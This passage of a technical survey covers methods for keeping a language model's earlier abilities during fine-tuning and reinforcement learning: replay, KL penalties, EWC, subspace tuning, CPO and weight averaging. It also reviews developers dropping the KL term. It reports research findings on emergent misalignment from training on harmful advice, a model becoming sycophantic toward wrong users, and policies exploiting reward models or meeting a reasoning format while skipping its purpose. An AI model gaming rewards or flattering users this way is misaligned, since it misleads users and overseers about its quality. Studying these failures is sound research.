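A developer who has replay text can train the policy to imitate it or penalize forward KL from the frozen model on it. Imitation changes a word's logit in proportion to $q-p$, and the KL penalty changes it in proportion to $p_0-p$, where $q$ is the word's frequency in the text, $p$ is the policy's probability for it, and $p_0$ is the frozen model's. If the frozen model generated the text, $q$ and $p_0$ are equal on average, so the two methods have the same average effect on the logit. If the text came from elsewhere,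 the effects differ. Suppose a word follows 20% of the time in such text, but the frozen model gives it 60%. While the policy still matches the frozen model, the KL penalty leaves the word's logit unchanged, but imitation lowers it.

*Forgetting in Language Models* tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Llama's original pretraining data isn't public, so the researchers used data from another model, OLMo 3, instead. They also had Llama write its own replay text, given only the marker that opens a document. A KL penalty on either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Training Llama to imitate the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay.

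In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for good behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area also behaves badly on unrelated questions. They tried to confine the bad advice to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of good and bad answers.

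The difference probably comes from the answers, since Qwen hadn't written them and some were good only compared with a worse alternative. Training the model to imitate them taught it the dataset's habits, while the KL penalty only penalized it for moving away from its original behavior. Mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better, so this result isn't evidence against replay in general.

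### A KL penalty on the new task, replay, or both

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares replay with an ordinary KL penalty and also combines the two. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 1,000 examples each. For replay, they also trained the models to predict passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text.

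Each cell gives the average points lost on six general benchmarks, then the points gained on the new task. The replay runs here use one web passage per training example.

| Model size | Neither | KL 0.001 | KL 0.01 | Replay | Replay, KL 0.001 | Replay, KL 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.3, 2.3 | 5.1, 2.5 | 1.8, 1.5 | 2.2, 2.4 | 1.3, 2.4 | 0.4, 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14.4, 2.1 | 6.7, 2.6 | 0.1, 1.8 | 4.1, 1.8 | 0.7, 2.5 | −0.7, 1.5 |
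| 7 billion | 17.1, 2.6 | 9.7, 2.7 | 1.0, 2.2 | 6.8, 2.6 | 3.7, 2.7 | −0.1, 2.0 |
| 14 billion | 20.9, 2.9 | 11.9, 3.0 | 2.0, 1.7 | 8.5, 2.7 | 5.3, 2.9 | 0.0, 1.3 |

The KL penalty alone did surprisingly well. Its formula averages over the fine-tuning data, so it didn't cover the benchmarks, yet at 0.01 it cut the average loss from 15.4 points to 1.2, a larger reduction than replay achieved. The price was more than a quarter of the learning, as the average gain fell from 2.5 points to 1.8. Replay with a KL coefficient of 0.001 kept all of the learning and lost 2.8 points. (The researchers describe replay as adding examples to the fine-tuning set, so in the combined runs the penalty may have covered the web text too. That would make them closer to the two-penalty design.)

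This is the best evidence so far that a penalty on the new task can protect other abilities. It conflicts with the finance and science sweep in *Towards Continual Learning*, where KL coefficients of the same size did not reliably protect them. That sweep trained all the weights on long worked solutions, so the model may have had to change much more.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found a similar trade-off. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers. A KL penalty of 0.1 on the fine-tuning data reduced bad behaviour on general questions by over 90% for every set, but it also reduced learning of the narrow task by 31% to 62%. Adding 5% general instruction data left the narrow learning intact and reduced the general bad behaviour by 78% to 95%. Randomly chosen general data sometimes made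 answers less coherent. The best overall results came from choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the original model does.

The KL penalty did worst on tasks that contradict what the model had already learned. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, the model trained with the penalty solved at most 1% of the problems, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or with added general data solved about 30% to 38%. However, the penalty slightly improved accuracy on questions in Faroese, so it doesn't always hurt performance on unusual tasks.

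They also ran a small reinforcement learning test, training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% with a beta of 0.1, and to 93.7% when general data made up 20% of the training. The test measured only learning, so the results don't show which run caused the least forgetting.

### RECAP

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied replay in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It first compared openly released vision-language reasoning models with the models they were built from, using six benchmarks that need little reasoning, including text recognition and judging the look of an image. In both Qwen2.5-VL families, the reasoning versions generally did worse at perception and robustness. MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored close to its supervised predecessor, perhaps because its developers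 trained it on a wide mix of skills.

The audit shows a pattern in released models but can't establish its cause, because the models' developers used different data and methods. Some low scores may not reflect lost ability. In later tests by Phan and colleagues, one reasoning model scored exactly zero on questions about diagrams, which suggests that the grader couldn't read its answers.

Their own training run is better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning problems, without a KL penalty, and report a 7% loss on perception. The model's score on LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a sentence describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6.

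Their method, RECAP, adds two kinds of replay to the reasoning data. One has the model locate objects in images and rewards it for accuracy, and the other uses supervised training on reading text in images. RECAP then adjusts the weight of each of the $K$ objectives during training. For objective $k$, let $\mu_k$ be the average loss over the latest 10 steps, $\tilde\mu_k$ the average over the 10 before that, and $\sigma_k$ the variation over all 20. The weight is

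$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},$$

with $T=5$. The ratio $\tilde\mu_k/\mu_k$ is large when a loss has recently fallen, and the other part of $s_k$ is large when it fluctuates. The weights always average one. The reward for correct formatting, for example, soon levels off, and RECAP then moves weight to answer accuracy, which still fluctuates.

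The table shows five of the nine benchmarks. VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their photos, MMMU-Pro has difficult questions in many subjects, and MathVerse has mathematics problems with diagrams.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 62.5 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
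| Replay in proportion to dataset size | 66.8 | 37.6 | 57.1 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Replay in equal shares | 65.2 | 38.1 | 54.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Smaller replay set | 64.8 | 35.5 | 63.8 | 31.9 | 37.6 |
| Equal shares and KL 0.01 | 65.1 | 39.6 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Forgetting affected fewer skills than the audit suggests. Training on reasoning alone raised seven of the nine scores and lowered two, LISA and OCRBench v2, a test of reading text in images. OCRBench v2 fell by less than a point. Every form of replay brought LISA back to about its original level, which makes sense because the replay data taught nearly the same skill. Replay with fixed weights also reduced the gains in reasoning, while RECAP preserved them.

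Adding a KL penalty to equal-share replay lowered eight of the nine scores, by up to 3.7 points. It raised OCRBench v2 by 1.5 points, which may reflect better retention. No run used a KL penalty without replay, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the penalty alone would have prevented the loss on LISA.

The formula probably does not account for all of RECAP's advantage. Late in training, $s_k$ is about 1.0 for formatting and 1.3 for accuracy, so their weights differ by only about 6%. Yet RECAP beat equal-share replay on all nine benchmarks, including by 7.9 points on VizWiz. The scores have no error ranges, so some of the gap could be variation between runs. The formula also gives less weight to an old skill that is getting worse than to one that is holding steady, which is awkward for a retention method. If the loss on an old skill doubles from one window to the next, the ratio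 falls to 0.5 and $s_k$ to about 0.7.

In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, RECAP beat equal-share replay on all six benchmarks and matched or beat MoDoMoDo, which trains extra models to search for the best data mix. The original model had scored lower on all six, so there was no forgetting to prevent. It scored only 6% on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, which is worse than guessing, so much of the improvement there probably came from learning the answer format.

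### What replay costs

Most developers who adapt an open model don't have its pretraining data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) starts from Nemotron 3 Super, which is fully open, so it could combine original post-training data with examples that the unmodified model generated. Others have to use substitutes. Self-generated text worked well in *Forgetting in Language Models*, but the work on approximate regularized replay found its models' own examples too uniform to help much. That work also got good results from imitating public web text, which had backfired with Llama. Developers therefore have to test a substitute on their own model.

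Replay may protect only the abilities it covers. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user was always right. The model began to agree with users who were wrong. Only examples of correcting users about divisors stopped this on divisor problems, while examples about capital cities didn't. In a toy task with seven categories of trigger words, they retrained the model on one category and it forgot the other six. Replaying one word from a forgotten category usually restored little more than that word, although replaying five could help other categories too.

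The extra compute is easier to predict. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) shows that if a fraction $\rho$ of the training steps go to replay, the same amount of new training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so using half the steps for replay doubles the total. The relative increase in compute should be smaller in reinforcement learning, since replayed text needs no new responses or scores. More replay has diminishing returns. In the Qwen fine-tuning runs without a KL penalty, one web passage per example cut the average loss from 15.4 to 5.4 points, but seven passages cut it only to 4.9.

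Replay may partly make up for its drawbacks by improving learning. Kotha and Liang found that replaying general text improved results on the new task, especially when pretraining had included little similar data. For 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised web-navigation success by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, replay allowed a higher learning rate without the usual forgetting, so training took less time.

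The developer must also choose a retention coefficient, and no value will work if the model has no room for new knowledge. *Forgetting in Language Models* shows this with 6-million-parameter models that learned English and then Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens of text per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, and the retention coefficient set the trade-off between them.

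### Replay and a faulty reward

Replay doesn't correct a faulty reward, because the replay term contains neither the reward nor the policy's answers to the task prompts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the gap between proxy and gold rewards depends on $1/\beta$ and the mean squared error between the two rewards, and replay changes neither. In the two-prompt example, perfect replay would hold accuracy on the other prompt at 90% for every beta, but at a beta of 0.5 the expected gold reward on the training prompt would still be −0.04.

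Training on earlier data could indirectly limit reward model exploitation when the exploit depends on losing an old ability. If a policy earns a high score for cheerfulness with incoherent text, training on ordinary prose should make such text less likely. It would do much less against an exploit written in good prose, such as an answer padded to please a reward model that prefers length. InstructGPT's human ratings are consistent with this limit, since they were poor with a KL coefficient of zero even when pretraining text was in the mix.

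Replay that uses rewards can add new ones for the model to exploit. Phan and colleagues tried giving the same reward for showing reasoning on every task, including finding objects in images. On that task, the model soon cut its reasoning from several hundred characters to a few dozen or almost none, so it followed the required format without serving the format's purpose. They concluded that the task didn't need written reasoning and dropped the reward there.

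## Retaining capabilities by constraining or averaging weights

Replay needs text or prompts that exercise the old abilities, and it may protect only the abilities that data covers. Another approach is to limit how much the model's weights change. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so limiting their changes can protect a model's French even if the developer has no French prompts. The hard part is to block the changes that damage old abilities without blocking the ones the new task needs.

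### Equal movement, unequal forgetting

The simplest limit is the L2 penalty, which subtracts

$$\lambda\sum_k(\theta_k-\theta_k^0)^2$$

from the training objective. Here $\theta_k$ is a weight, $\theta_k^0$ is its value before the new training, and $\lambda$ is the retention coefficient. The penalty treats all weights alike, although some matter far more to old abilities than others.

Suppose a model has two weights and answers an old question correctly 90% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.2. Changing the weights by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ changes the log-odds by $10\delta_1+\delta_2$. Lowering either weight by 0.2 gives the same L2 penalty, but lowering the first cuts accuracy to 55%, while lowering the second cuts it only to 88%.

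Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own importance:

$$\lambda\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\theta_k^0)^2,\qquad F_k=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial\theta_k}\right)^{2}\right].$$

$F_k$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's log-probabilities on the old task respond to weight $k$. The KL divergence between the old and new policies on old-task prompts is zero when the weights haven't moved, and so is its slope. For small weight changes, the divergence is therefore approximately quadratic, with the coefficient set by the Fisher information. This means EWC approximately penalizes the KL divergence on the old task, and that divergence bounds forgetting.

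In the example, $F_1$ is 9 and $F_2$ is 0.09. Suppose the new task requires the changes to the two weights to add up to −0.2. The L2 penalty splits the total change equally, and accuracy on the old question falls to 75%. EWC puts 99% of the total change on the second weight, and accuracy falls only to 88%.

An even better solution is to raise the first weight by 0.022 and lower the second by 0.222. This meets the new task's requirement and leaves the old answer unchanged, because the two effects cancel. EWC does not find this solution because it scores each weight separately. Recording how pairs of weights interact would take a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to store for a language model.

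EWC also needs old-task data to estimate the Fisher information, so it only partly avoids replay's main drawback. Its results in reinforcement learning are mixed. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, fine-tuned agents on two video games, NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, and on a four-stage robot task. The agents already had skills they would need later in each task, but tended to forget them while practising the early parts. EWC generally beat ordinary fine-tuning, though its NetHack score fell after some training. It always did worse than a forward KL penalty on stored situations from the agent's earlier training.

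Wołczyk and colleagues also applied the same KL penalty to situations the agent encountered as it trained, which is closer to the usual penalty in language model training. This gave the best result in NetHack, where the original agent already played the opening fairly well, and helped raise the best score for a neural network from 5,000 to over 10,000 points. It failed completely on the other two tasks because it tied the agent to a reference that had never learned the early stages. These agents weren't language models, and the researchers scored only the new task, but the results support the earlier argument that the choice of prompts and the choice of reference both matter.

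### Limiting the directions of change

LoRA limits the form of the change. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as $W$. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not its size or which directions it takes. So LoRA can still change the directions that old abilities depend on most.

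Subspace tuning, the method proposed in *Towards Continual Learning*, chooses the directions explicitly. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into parts, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output with a certain strength. The researchers assume that the strongest parts carry most of the pretrained abilities. They collect the top output directions in a matrix $U$ and the top input directions in $V$, and replace each proposed update $\Delta W$ with

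$$(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

For a two-by-two matrix whose strongest part lies along the first row and column, this keeps only the bottom-right entry of the update and zeroes the other three. The default setting protects 99% of the directions. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 input and 41 output directions free, so there are 1,681 independent numbers to train, about 0.01% of the total.

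The projection has to come after the optimizer because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can push a projected gradient back into protected directions. The researchers showed this by training a small Qwen model on eight simple facts and measuring its loss on unrelated sentences. That loss rose by 13.0 with no constraint, 0.72 when they projected the gradient, and 0.13 when they projected Adam's final update.

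The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked solutions in four subjects. Each cell gives accuracy on the new subject, then the average score on five benchmarks of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The subspace runs recalculated the protected directions every ten steps.

| Subject | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Subspace tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2, 81.0 | 77.6, 55.5 | 84.0, 80.2 |
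| Finance | 70.5, 81.0 | 72.3, 23.7 | 75.3, 75.7 |
| Pathology | 78.3, 81.0 | 80.4, 34.7 | 82.1, 72.3 |
| Medicine | 74.8, 81.0 | 72.9, 36.3 | 76.6, 71.2 |

These are large improvements in retention, and a KL penalty on the same kind of training data produced no comparable improvement. But the model had little to learn in three of the subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse at medicine, so matching that accuracy is little evidence of learning. Retention in those three subjects was better, at 77 to 82 points, when the protected directions were fixed from the start, but accuracy on pathology and medicine ended below the original model's.

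Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct benefited less. When it learned to use software tools, subspace tuning raised its average score on earlier abilities from 57.2 to 62.9, compared with 68.5 for the original model. On science, the model could learn the task only after the protection was loosened to 90%, and it then retained earlier abilities no better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers say that the best learning rate may differ between the two methods and that they haven't fully tuned the comparison. Joshi and colleagues removed most of the forgetting from several supervised runs by changing only the learning rate and batch size, so a better-tuned baseline could narrow the gap considerably.

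All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning or self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own rewritten answers. *Towards Continual Learning* cites evidence that updates from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already fall mostly outside the strongest directions. If so, the projection would remove less from these updates and should make less difference.

### Continual Policy Optimization

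Luo and colleagues developed a weight penalty for reinforcement learning on a sequence of tasks. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), starts from the same approximation as EWC but avoids calculating the Fisher information. It assumes that the weights that changed most while the model learned a task matter most to that task.

The argument for this runs as follows. A policy-gradient update is the reward signal multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability, and the Fisher information is the average square of that same gradient. For simple gradient descent near a fixed policy, they prove that

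$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\theta_k)^2\big]=\eta^2\sigma_A^2\,C_k\,F_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_A^2$ the average squared reward signal, and $C_k$ a factor that depends on gradient noise and on how consistently the reward pushes weight $k$ in one direction. If $C_k$ is about the same for every weight, ranking the weights by expected squared movement gives the same order as ranking them by Fisher information.

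CPO then works in four steps:

1. Train on the first task with no weight penalty.
2. In each weight matrix, find the weights that moved most and add them to a protected set. Luo and colleagues took the top 2.5% for their two larger models and 10% for the smallest.
3. Train on the next task with a penalty on the average absolute movement of the protected weights, measured from their values at the end of the previous task.
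4. Add the weights that moved most during this task to the protected set, and repeat.

The penalty uses absolute movement (an L1 penalty) rather than squared movement. A squared penalty has almost no slope near zero, so even a small reward gradient moves every protected weight slightly, and the small changes add up. An L1 penalty has a constant slope, so a weight stays where it is unless the reward gradient exceeds that slope.

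The table compares CPO with GSPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, on the five tasks of the MRCL benchmark. The last column gives the change from the original model's average score on benchmarks other than these five tasks.

| Model size | Method | Just after learning | At the end | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | −4.0 |
| 2 billion | CPO | 65.3% | 53.8% | −0.1 |
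| 4 billion | GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −8.6 |
| 4 billion | CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | +4.8 |
| 8 billion | GSPO | 69.4% | 55.6% | −6.0 |
| 8 billion | CPO | 69.2% | 67.5% | +5.3 |

CPO learned the new tasks about as well as GSPO and forgot much less, especially at the two larger sizes. Its final accuracy was also well above GRPO's with a KL penalty at both sizes where Luo and colleagues tested that penalty. As with the KL penalty, much of the difference from GSPO comes from navigation, which accounts for a little over half of CPO's advantage at 4 billion parameters and about two-thirds at 8 billion.

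The averages for outside benchmarks also don't show some large losses. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 68.2 to 49.4 with CPO, a larger drop than with GSPO. The smallest model lost 18 points at counting objects. CPO protects only the weights that moved during the new tasks, so it has no direct way to find the weights that pretrained abilities depend on. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gains on other benchmarks come from skills that carried over from one task to the next because later training didn't erase them.

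The proof covers only simple gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW rescales each weight's steps, which weakens the link between the size of a weight's gradients and how far the weight moves. Luo and colleagues relax the requirement on $C_k$, which needs to be large only for a substantial share of the important weights, but they still assume simple gradient descent.

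Their ablation on the 4-billion-parameter model is better evidence that the selection works. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO. Protecting the weights that moved most, but with a squared penalty, gave 57.4%. Combining movement-based selection with the L1 penalty gave 67.3%. KL measured directly on the earlier tasks also stayed much lower with CPO than with GSPO. The results tables don't include EWC, so they don't show whether movement identifies the weights to protect as well as the Fisher information it replaces.

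### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Weight averaging leaves training alone and corrects the model afterwards. If $\theta_0$ is the set of weights before reinforcement learning and $\theta$ the set after it, the averaged model has weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

For small weight changes, the KL divergence on old tasks is quadratic in the size of the change, so an average with $\alpha=0.5$ has about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's divergence. If the reward rises with diminishing returns between the two models, the average keeps more than half of the reward gain. The developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

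In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared averaging with most of the other methods for retaining capabilities. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public, and trained it on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Their main runs used rejection sampling rather than PPO. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and then learned to imitate the answers that the reward model scored highest.

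As the reward rose during training, benchmark scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation steadily declined, while scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell. Early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties, LoRA and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs all reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging weights gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all of these methods.

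For the KL penalty, Lin and colleagues switched to PPO and tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger coefficients partly reduced forgetting, but averaging retained much more at the same reward. This result is somewhat more favorable to the KL penalty than the InstructGPT sweep. They couldn't usefully go below 0.05 because the model then collapsed before reaching its best reward, which they saw across more than 20 runs. In this setup, beta also had to keep training stable, which further limited their choice of value.

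Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay did better than the KL penalty and beat averaging on reading comprehension, but it lost to averaging on common sense and translation. They attribute those losses to limited coverage. The replayed text came to at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining, so some abilities may hardly have appeared in it.

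In this comparison, each point on the averaging curve took almost no extra compute, while each KL coefficient needed its own unstable PPO run. The comparison dates from 2023, used a small model and reported trade-offs as plots, so the ranking may not hold for current models or for training with verifiable rewards.

### Different averages for different layers

Early stopping also shortens the path between the old and new models, so the drift argument doesn't explain why averaging works better. Lin and colleagues propose that the two models rely on partly different features of the input, and that the averaged model can use both sets. In their simplified theory, averaging two models for similar tasks works like doubling the number of features if the models share none, and has no effect if they share all of them. If the tasks are unrelated, averaging doesn't help with either task.

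They expected early layers to benefit most, because these layers represent basic properties of words that every task needs. To check, they divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, at least initially.

Their layer-specific method gives each block its own $\alpha$ while holding the average across blocks fixed. It picks the values that make the averaged model most likely to produce about 2,000 high-reward answers written by the fully trained model. The method again improved the trade-off for both rejection sampling and DPO. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than using three. At the same average $\alpha$, more blocks gave a higher reward but lower reading comprehension, probably because the additional $\alpha$ values let the method overfit to the reward.

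Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$ and find that it doesn't hurt alignment performance. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, under which $\alpha=0.2$ would keep only a fifth of the change from training. The 0.2 may be the share given to the old weights, so anyone using the method should test both $\alpha=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.8$.

### Whether averaging also limits exploitation

Averaging pulls the policy back towards its starting point on every prompt, including the training prompts. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, the average should exploit it less. This would look like a drawback on plots like those from Lin and colleagues, because the reward axis shows the score from their own reward model. That score could fall because the policy lost something people wanted, or because it stopped exploiting an error.

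The 2022 scaling law gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be, if averaged policies lie on the same curve of gold reward against drift as trained ones and averaging shrinks $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, in proportion to $\alpha$. With the earlier values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, a run that continued to $d=10.3$ has a gold reward gain of only 0.7. Averaging halfway back reduces $d$ to about 5.2 and raises the gain to 1.8, almost the maximum. If the run had instead stopped at its peak, averaging halfway would cut the gain from 1.8 to 1.5. Both assumptions are doubtful for changes this large, but the example shows why the best $\alpha$ for gold reward depends on how far training has gone.

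The closest measurement in Lin and colleagues' paper uses GPT-4 as an outside judge. They applied layer-specific averaging to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, and its win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, while reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. For a second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate barely changed, from 11.3% to 11.5%, while reading and translation improved by similar amounts. The win rates show no loss of quality, as we would expect if averaging had undone some overoptimization. But the changes are small, and without the training reward for the same models, they don't show whether any exploitation was present before averaging.

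Researchers have also averaged weights to address problems closer to reward model exploitation. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averages the weights of policies trained on different rewards and argues, by analogy with results on image classifiers, that this makes errors in any one reward less harmful. Lin and colleagues mention a related method, averaging the weights of several reward models to make the training reward more robust. Like reward ensembles, both methods should do little about errors that all the rewards share.

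Averaging with the original model adds a second coefficient, $\alpha$, but doesn't cleanly separate the two jobs, because $\alpha$ affects both exploitation and forgetting, just as $\beta$ does. However, a developer can measure both effects at many values of $\alpha$ after a single training run. The L2 penalty also affects both, because it penalizes every change to the weights, and each new value of its coefficient requires another run.

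CPO and subspace tuning come closer to separating the two jobs, because they block some changes and allow others. In the earlier two-prompt example, such a method would reduce $c$, the interference between the training prompt and the other prompt, without changing which response the reward favours. CPO's results are consistent with this, since it learned new tasks as well as GSPO did while forgetting less.

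The same selectivity makes these methods unlikely to prevent exploitation. If a model can learn science through a tiny fraction of its weight directions, it can probably learn to exploit a reward model through them too. Luo and colleagues used rule-based rewards and didn't measure exploitation, but their setup hints that a weight penalty may not be enough. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward for any answer under 20 words to stop the policy from collapsing into very short answers, and they did this for CPO as well as for the methods without a weight penalty.

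## What happens when the KL term is removed

Training with verifiable rewards partly tests whether the KL term has two jobs. If a program judges every answer correctly, the policy has no reward errors to exploit, so the penalty needs another justification, such as preserving pretrained capabilities. Many developers now set the KL coefficient, beta, to zero for this kind of training. Most justified this by citing a lower risk of exploitation, lower cost or faster training, and few checked how it affected the model's other abilities.

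### Who removed it, and why

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue against using the KL penalty with rule-based rewards in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without two of its normalization steps. They explain that the penalty normally keeps the policy close to the text on which a learned reward model is accurate. A rule-based checker's accuracy doesn't depend on this, so they set beta to zero throughout. This also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs, and they thought it might improve results.

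In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO on mathematics and reasoning problems. They tested KL terms in the reward and in the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model. Leaving out both gave the best average score on two mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond. They also report that the KL terms slowed training, used computation and needed tuning.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason for removing the KL term. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the researchers considered the restriction unnecessary. In the paper's results table, five changes raise the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. Removing the KL term isn't one of them, so the table doesn't show what it contributed. *Magistral* (2025), which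 describes the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, makes a similar argument. The policy "diverges substantially regardless", and the researchers couldn't justify the computation for a reference model.

Lambert lists several more recent cases in *Q&A 3*, a set of course slides from 2026. Lambert quotes *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as removing the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert also notes that the report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never mentions KL in its reinforcement learning objective, and says that omitting the term without comment is the default at the frontier. Such an omission is weaker evidence of removal than a stated coefficient of zero, but it suggests that developers no longer feel they have to explain the choice.

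The practice also spread by citation. *UloRL* (2025) drops the term "following DAPO", and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeats the argument about reward models. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) had earlier set beta to zero when training models on number puzzles, because the true reward was available. With a learned reward model, the researchers found no useful setting because a strong penalty impeded learning and a weak one let performance fall.

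*DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known exception, but its KL penalty was so light that it is a weak example of what a real restraint toward the original model would do. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimal policy would multiply the reference policy's odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by $e^{1000}$, and DeepSeek also repeatedly replaced the reference policy. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1 itself, the clipping parameter was 10, so clipping took effect only once an output had become 11 times as likely as when the model sampled it, compared with the usual 1.2 times.

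### What the reasons leave out

If the checker is reliable, the argument for Dr. GRPO is sound for exploitation, but it doesn't cover retention. In the earlier two-prompt example, correcting the reward removed the need for a penalty against exploitation, but accuracy on the other prompt fell exactly as before. Liu and colleagues had little reason to worry about this because, in their main recipe, they trained a specialized mathematics model and tested it on mathematics, but the same reasoning is riskier for a general assistant.

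The argument in *DAPO* and *Magistral* has a different gap. If a policy moves far from the reference despite a penalty, the penalty was too weak to hold it, but the movement could still be harmful. A large KL doesn't prove harm, though, because tiny changes at each token add up over a long response. Developers can only find out whether the movement was harmful by testing the policy's other abilities.

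A good reply to this criticism is that reinforcement learning may preserve other abilities without a KL penalty. The language-model runs in *RL's Razor* had no penalty and lost almost nothing on unrelated benchmarks, and Lai and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference on earlier tasks. Lambert broadly accepts that verifiable rewards remove the overoptimization problem, and adds an observation from Tülu 3, an open post-training project at the Allen Institute for AI. Its models were good at changing selectively, for example by "learning math without OOD degradation", meaning without getting worse on tasks unlike the training data. Lambert worked on the training, but the slide gives neither scores nor the beta used, so we can't tell from it what removing the penalty did.

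Current pipelines may also repair forgetting later. Lambert describes an emerging approach in which developers train several specialist models in parallel, then train one student model on its own responses to match all the specialists. If the mathematics specialist has forgotten how to write well, the student can still learn writing from another specialist, so developers have less reason to restrain each one.

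### Abilities measured without a penalty

Two of the reports on models trained without the penalty give scores from before and after training. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model and Magistral Medium.

| Model | Ability tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 55.1 | 74.4 |
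| Magistral Medium | Calling software functions | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Magistral Medium | Following instructions | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Magistral Medium | Questions about images (MMMU) | about 65 | 70 |

The image result is the most surprising, because Mistral trained the model only on text. The researchers thought image skills might decline, but they report no regression on most of the image benchmarks they ran.

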